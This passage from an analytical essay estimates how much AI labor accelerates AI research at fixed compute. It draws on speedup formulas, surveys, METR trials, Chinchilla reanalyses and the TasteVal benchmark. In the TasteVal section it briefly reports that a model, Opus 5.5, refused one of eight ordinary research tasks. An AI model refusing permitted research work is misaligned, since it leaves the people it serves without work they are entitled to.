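Cotra starts from the doubled pace and works back to the change in labor. A model's capabilities depend on both software and training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. For example, software has to improve three times as fast if it previously supplied half of all progress, or two and a half times as fast if it supplied two-thirds.

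Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. If labor and compute have equal exponents and research compute grows as before, labor has to rise by the square of that range, four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work.

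This calculation depends on the point that Tadepalli disputes. If research compute had grown in step with labor, both inputs would need to be only two to three times higher, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The public evidence therefore fits both a company whose researchers are three times as productive and have three times as many chips, and a company whose researchers are nine times as productive and have no extra chips. Only the first would slow down a lot if it could no longer add chips.

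Uncertainty in the benchmark widens the range further. If the index directly measures software progress and compute is fixed, Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers must be 1.8 times as productive to accelerate progress by a factor of 1.4, and 3.2 times as productive for a factor of 1.9. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 corresponds to researchers who are 1.2 to 7 times as productive.

Cotra finds it striking that the estimate of a tenfold speedup is close to what Anthropic's staff say informally, that internal models make them about twelve times faster. Even if the estimate is right, we can infer little from it about the effect of hiring more people. Cotra compares the speedup to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration however many people it hired.

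Estimates were lower before the assessment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR published.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that, in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into its shared software as in 2021 to 2024. In July 2026, Kwa asked how much faster a researcher must be working to produce that much code.

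In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding. Research output is then the square root of code output times the square root of everything else, so eight times as much code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times as much research.

An obvious objection is that code isn't the scarce input, so writing more of it hardly helps. Kwa tests this by varying σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between coding and other work. A low σ means that extra code is of little use without more of the other work:

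| σ | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The speedup barely changes with σ. When σ is low, researchers move their time from coding to other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time for everything else. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller improvement in coding speed is enough to explain the extra code.

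If other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double, because researchers who no longer had to code would have twice as much time for other work and would need only twice as much code to go with it. Kwa therefore rules out a strict bottleneck. Kwa also rules out any σ below 0.5, because that would require AI to make coding more than 23 times as fast.

But still faster coding may not help much. If σ is 0.5, even instant coding would raise the researcher speedup only from 2.75 to 4. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who is already "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

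The inference also assumes that people write code only when it is the best use of their time. With AI, they may write things they would once have skipped, because writing them has become easy or fun. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks. AI may also need more lines for the same function. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Suppose AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same work and, after that adjustment, half of the code is nearly worthless. Useful code then increases by a factor of about 2.7, and the speedup falls to 1.6.

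Kwa also thinks AI probably helps less with important code than with routine code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa settles on about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with these assumptions and conclusions.

The calculation covers only the researchers' own work. Some of the extra code presumably defines experiments, which need chips to run. In Greenblatt's formula, if researchers become 2.83 times as fast but research compute stays the same, progress becomes only 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as fast. This may be why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's effect on its overall progress was well short of a doubling, although the company hasn't published its method.

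### Five researchers imagine 900 times the labor

The evidence so far covers speedups of up to about twelve times, so people have to guess about much larger ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies.

The researchers imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, giving it 900 times as much labor. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would have their own chips to run on. The interviewers first asked how much faster a real project that had taken at least a month would have gone. They then asked how long the company would need for progress that would normally take three, ten or 30 years.

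The answers ranged from 2 to 20 times the normal pace. Most of the five thought the time experiments take would be the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so more labor would not speed things up enormously. Another saw many things to improve, such as model designs, training data and optimizers, but testing each of them would require compute.

The researchers disagreed about how much more a company could learn from the same chips. Some expected large gains from better-designed experiments. One suggested that a few experiments are far more valuable than the rest, and that a company with abundant labor would find more of them. A more skeptical researcher said people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose them. One researcher expected little improvement in how chips are used, because companies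 already put great effort into allocating GPUs. Another thought a company of AI workers could avoid a lot of poor communication and pointless work.

Small experiments would gain the most, because writing their code often takes longer than running them. Large experiments would gain less, since researchers usually find the bugs at small scale first. But researchers can't answer every question with small runs. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2.

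Greenblatt's formula predicts that 900 times the labor would make the pace 42 times as fast, which is about twice the highest answer. The gap shrinks if we account for researchers getting in each other's way. With the same exponents as before, 30 copies of a researcher do the work of 3 to 11 researchers who don't have this problem. The formula then predicts a pace 11 to 24 times as fast, which fits the more optimistic answers. A twofold speedup would require a much tighter limit on what labor can do without compute.

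A sample of five people is too small to settle which is right. Forethought found them through its own contacts and thinks they represent researchers who expect fast progress. They also answered before AI agents did much research. Because compute keeps growing in the scenario, their answers are probably somewhat higher than they would be for a fixed stock of chips.

### Surveys and small trials

Surveys have larger samples but ask a narrower question. They measure how much more people think they get done with AI, using whatever compute their employer has. METR (2026) compares two results, a speedup of about four in the documentation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and about two in METR's own survey, and advises caution with both. Greenblatt's formula turns such reports into a pace of software progress with research compute unchanged:

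| Estimate | Researcher speedup | Pace with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | about 2 | 1.5 |
| Kwa, from Anthropic's code | about 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | about 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff, informal reports in late 2026 | about 12 | 3.9 |

The last column's figures for the surveys are probably too high. Someone who says AI has quadrupled their output may mean that they finish certain tasks four times as fast, while meetings and waiting take as long as before. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about the value of the work to respondents, their teams or their managers. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's figure of 4 meant all work had become four times as fast.

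METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey that Anthropic used in a February 2026 risk report. It objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarse answer options, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. Even with a detailed definition, some of the people METR asked about a threefold acceleration of AI progress for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) seem to have understood the term differently than METR intended.

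People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Newer tools may well have reversed that result, but METR (2026) could not measure this reliably in a follow-up because more and more developers declined to take part. They didn't want to work without AI, so the study probably lost many of the people AI helped most.

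METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

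This is better evidence than a survey because the assignment was random and the script's running time is easy to measure. But the pilot compares two AI models on one small task, and it measures progress per hour of human work. An assistant that ran more experiments in each hour would also look faster, even if it used more GPU time to get the same result.

No AI company appears to have published a trial that varied the amount of research labor while holding experiment compute fixed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomizing compute budgets. A company could also vary labor by giving extra agents to randomly chosen teams for a few months. Every team's GPU quota would stay the same, and the agents' own inference would come from a separate budget.

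## Cases of research that needs little new compute

Published cases give some idea of what extra researchers could do at a company whose chips are all busy. These researchers can reanalyze finished runs, combine several experiments into one run, remove waste, or choose the next experiment more carefully. Researchers have done all of these using few chips, but some of this work runs out much sooner than the rest.

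### Correcting a study without repeating it

In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. Their study is known as Chinchilla, after the 70-billion-parameter model that they then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. They analyzed the runs in three ways. Two of the analyses recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third implied about 70. It used the formula

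L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the reason for the disagreement without training any models. They didn't have the original results, so they recovered 240 of them from a chart whose PDF stored the exact position and color of every point. The position gave a model's size and compute, and the color gave its loss to within about 0.01. When they fitted the formula to these points, it also gave an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter.

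The original team had averaged the fitting errors across runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants, as one of the original researchers later confirmed. The same mistake made the results look far too certain. The precision reported for one exponent would have required about 600,000 runs.

A company that made this mistake with Chinchilla's compute would use 70 tokens per parameter, training a 37-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. By the corrected formula, it would need about 17% more compute to reach the same loss as with 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind avoided the mistake because it followed the other two analyses.

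The first reanalysis of the study changed the recommended ratio from 70 to 20, and two later checks left it at 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the published sizes of all 50 model designs differed from those given by a standard formula, in one case by 15.2%. They redid the analysis with three versions of the sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, wrote software that reads such charts automatically. They used it to recover 115 runs from a Chinchilla chart and confirmed that the exponent was more than 40 times as uncertain as first reported.

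Software like this could check thousands of charts, but many studies would still be hard to redo. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results. A company's own staff would have better records.

Existing data eventually become too limited to settle a question. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and extended the fitted curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. In each set, they found curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard method's curve but gave very different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss. The estimates differed by factors ranging from 14 in one set to 146 in another.

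Part of this spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit, and better software can fix that. But in a simulated example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75. More analysts can't settle which curve is right, so the company needs a larger run.

### Learning from other people's models

Researchers can also look for patterns across models that others have already trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in the scores. With measures like these, they could use the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. They trained no models, and estimated that others could make similar predictions for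 a new benchmark by testing only 10 to 20 models.

Ruan and colleagues say that studying public models can't replace training runs for choosing pretraining settings. Public models differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which setting made one of them better.

A much larger successor, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), uses about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones to estimate how well the best models do at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, curves fitted to older models also held for newer ones. In mathematics, where research was moving fastest, newer models kept beating the curve, so old results went out of date soonest. Running the evaluations used the most compute, and about 20% of that compute would have given nearly the same curves.

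*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reduces evaluation further by predicting missing scores from a public table where 77% of entries are blank. The method is less suited to models stronger than any in the table, which are the ones a leading company cares about most.

Old runs can also replace new ones. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) starts from 88 small models trained on one dataset. The researchers then trained only eight models on a second dataset and predicted losses on it almost as well as if they had trained 88. If all the runs were the same size, this would save 91% of the compute for the second dataset.

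### Ten experiments in one training run

A company that has to train a model anyway can use the run to answer several questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, did ten experiments while training a single model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Judging by its size, the run took about 2,000 GPU-hours, around seven times as much compute as one of Hugging Face's tests. Ten separate runs would have taken about 20,000 GPU-hours.

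Together, the experiments changed only 1.8% of the training data. In one, Bordt and Pawelczyk added facts about fictional entities and varied how often they appeared, to find out how much repetition the model needed to learn them. In another, they put the answers to benchmark questions in the training data. The score on those questions rose by about one percentage point when an answer was included four times, and by 19 points when it was included 144 times. They didn't need a control run because they could compare their model with OLMo-2-1B, a public model trained in nearly the same way without the changes.

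Such a run is useful only if the experiments don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this beforehand with short runs:

1. They took a checkpoint, a saved copy of the public model from partway through its training.
2. For each experiment, they trained a separate copy for a few steps, with about 1% of the data coming from that experiment.
3. They measured the outcomes of all the experiments on every copy.
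4. They trained one more copy on the data from all the experiments together.

Two experiments interfere if the data for one changes the outcome of the other. A check for interference using a few steps of training worked on benchmarks that were likely to overlap, where training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The check found no significant interference among the ten experiments, but it was unsuitable for one of them, on memorizing text word for word. It could also miss effects that build up slowly.

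In the main run, five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reached the same conclusions. The model was also nearly as accurate as the public model on unrelated questions (55.2% compared with 55.5%).

Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments in one training run if they target similar behavior or change a large share of the data. A single run also can't compare two optimizers or two model designs, since it has only one of each, so the method can't be used for much of the research that makes models more efficient. It suits questions about what models memorize, how they learn facts and how attackers could poison their data.

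Nobody has tested how many experiments can fit into one run. A hundred experiments of the same average size would together change 18% of the data, which is no longer a small change.

### Reusing saved checkpoints

The interference check was possible only because OLMo-2's developers had published checkpoints from the middle of training. Anyone can train one of these checkpoints for a few more steps on changed data and see the effect, without repeating the earlier training.

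Large sets of public runs can support studies that their creators didn't plan. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reuses the *DataDecide* runs, which compared data recipes, to train a neural network that predicts how a model's benchmark scores will develop. The network predicted scores more accurately than the usual formulas, including for datasets and model types absent from its training data. A company could use such predictions to stop weak runs early.

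Public checkpoints are less helpful for testing a new idea, because they reflect only the choices their creators tried. A researcher with a new optimizer can test it briefly from an existing checkpoint, but has to train a model from scratch to see its full effect.

### Less waste and faster code

The averaging mistake in the Chinchilla study was easy to fix because the runs themselves were sound. A bug in the training code takes more compute to fix. Hugging Face had trained SmolLM3 on a trillion tokens when it found a bug in how its code split the model across GPUs, and it restarted the training. The discarded run had used about an eleventh of the compute for the full training, or 25,000 GPU-hours, as much as 87 of the company's tests.

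Suppose that bugs, crashes and badly planned runs waste 20% of a company's GPU-hours, and that extra researchers halve the waste by checking code and plans beforehand. The useful share rises from 80% to 90%, so the company gets 12.5% more useful runs from the same chips. This gain lasts, but each further halving adds less, with 5.6% from the second and 2.6% from the third. Even perfect checking could add only 25% in total.

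Faster code has a similar limit, because the gain depends on how much of a run it affects. The best agents in *AREAL-RSI* wrote GPU kernels with running times up to 28% shorter than those of independent agents. If such a kernel originally took 30% of a run, the whole run would be 8.4% shorter and the company could do about 9% more runs. A single fix often saves much less. In METR's speedrun test, GPT-5.5's faster data loader saved about 0.4%.

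Automated researchers can also reduce the compute they use for their own reasoning. In preliminary tests for *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change that let an agent reuse more of the text it had already processed. This cut the cost of running that agent to about a fifth, with no measured loss in performance. If agents and experiments share chips, the freed compute can go to experiments.

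Improving the training method itself can save much more compute. Thanks to the NanoGPT speedrun, the same chips can now train its small model about 30 times as often. But these gains needed new ideas and experiments to test them.

### What two speedrun contributors spent

METR interviewed two people who set 25 of the speedrun's first 82 records. One of them said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. Each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, that buys between 1,000 and 2,700 GPU-hours, or enough for about three to nine of Hugging Face's tests. They mostly worked on one GPU at a time and used a full eight-GPU machine only for final tests.

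METR asked in detail about six records, and the people who set them estimated that each took about 24 hours of work, worth $3,600 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour. The GPUs cost about $240 to $320 per record, so compute was less than a tenth of the combined cost. For METR's agents, by contrast, experiments made up most of the cost.

The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. For one record, a contributor spent about 20 hours studying the model's behavior before finding a promising hypothesis, then three to five hours tuning it on an H100. Another record took three days and about 30 ideas, only one of which worked. One contributor estimated spending 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which the per-record figures don't include.

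METR estimates that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, and that this changed little as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. This is the best evidence here that more labor can keep producing progress in some research. However, the sample is small and includes only successful contributors, and METR considers its estimates of their time very uncertain. The contest also has unusually short runs. If each test took 288 GPU-hours, 30 failed ideas would cost $13,000 to $26,000 in compute, and the same contributors might well have called compute the bottleneck.

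### Better decisions with the same chip

*TasteVal* measures how much better decisions improve research results when compute is fixed. Its eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models and making models resist harmful prompts. On each task, a researcher has 40 hours on one H100 and can run only one experiment at a time. The researcher describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Because everyone uses the same coding agent, differences in the results come mainly from how well the researcher plans and interprets experiments.

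Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, with at least two on every task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach its final score and an AI model reached the same score in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match a 40-hour human attempt. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to between 35 and nine hours. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary.

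This result concerns the quality of judgment, because every attempt had one researcher and one chip. It doesn't show what a second copy of Opus 5.5 would add. The copy would have to share the same 40 hours and might well suggest the same experiments. The result also doesn't mean that a company could manage with fewer than half its chips. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that a researcher who is twice as efficient needs half the time on the same hardware, rather than half the hardware. A longer series of experiments allows more rounds of learning, while extra chips only allow more experiments in each round.

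Extra labor can help if it is spent thinking more about each experiment. In one version of the test, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking during each experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and decided beforehand when it would stop a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, while total cost rose by 53%. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain is 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, so the gain may not be real.

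If researchers could predict a result well enough, they wouldn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 finished experiments and compared them with a simple baseline, which predicts that each score will be the same as the previous one. The best models closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap around 2030, but for now many experiments still have to be run.

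The tests also favor the models in some ways. Each task has a clear score that takes little time to measure, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert standard, though the drop was not statistically significant and the experts had worked with the scoring rule visible.

The submissions also mostly combined or adjusted known methods. None of the 540 that Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify contained a genuinely new component, nor did any of the experts' submissions.

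*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problem to study, which is harder to score. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. Additional human reviewers may therefore disagree about which proposals should get compute.

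### How much labor this work can absorb

| Work | Does the gain repeat? | What limits extra researchers | When a larger run is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Only as new results appear | How much the existing data can reveal | When several curves fit equally well |
| Shared runs | With each new run | Interference, and questions that need a run of their own | When an effect appears only in larger models |
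| Debugging | Mostly once, then again after major changes to the code | How much compute the company wastes | Seldom, though some bugs show up only at full scale |
| Faster code | With each new model design or type of chip | The maximum speed of the hardware | To check that the code works on many GPUs |
| Better choices | With every experiment | How well anyone can predict results | To confirm the gain at the target scale |

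Gains of different kinds multiply. If a company gets 12.5% more out of its experiment budget by reducing waste, 9% more from a faster kernel and 38% more from more careful thought, the budget works as if it were about 69% larger. That would be valuable, but it is small compared with a tenfold or hundredfold increase in researchers. After that, progress has to come mostly from new ideas and better choices.

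Those ideas eventually compete for large runs. Suppose a company has enough compute for four large confirmation runs a month, and its researchers produce four equally promising ideas, so it tests them all. If extra researchers raise the number of ideas to 12, the company can still confirm only four. But if small-run results have a correlation of 0.6 with the ideas' true gains, the four it picks will be about 0.6s better on average than the original four, where s is again the standard deviation of the true gains. With 120 ideas, they would be about 1.3s better. Ten times as many ideas roughly doubles the improvement, provided the company has enough chips for the extra small runs.
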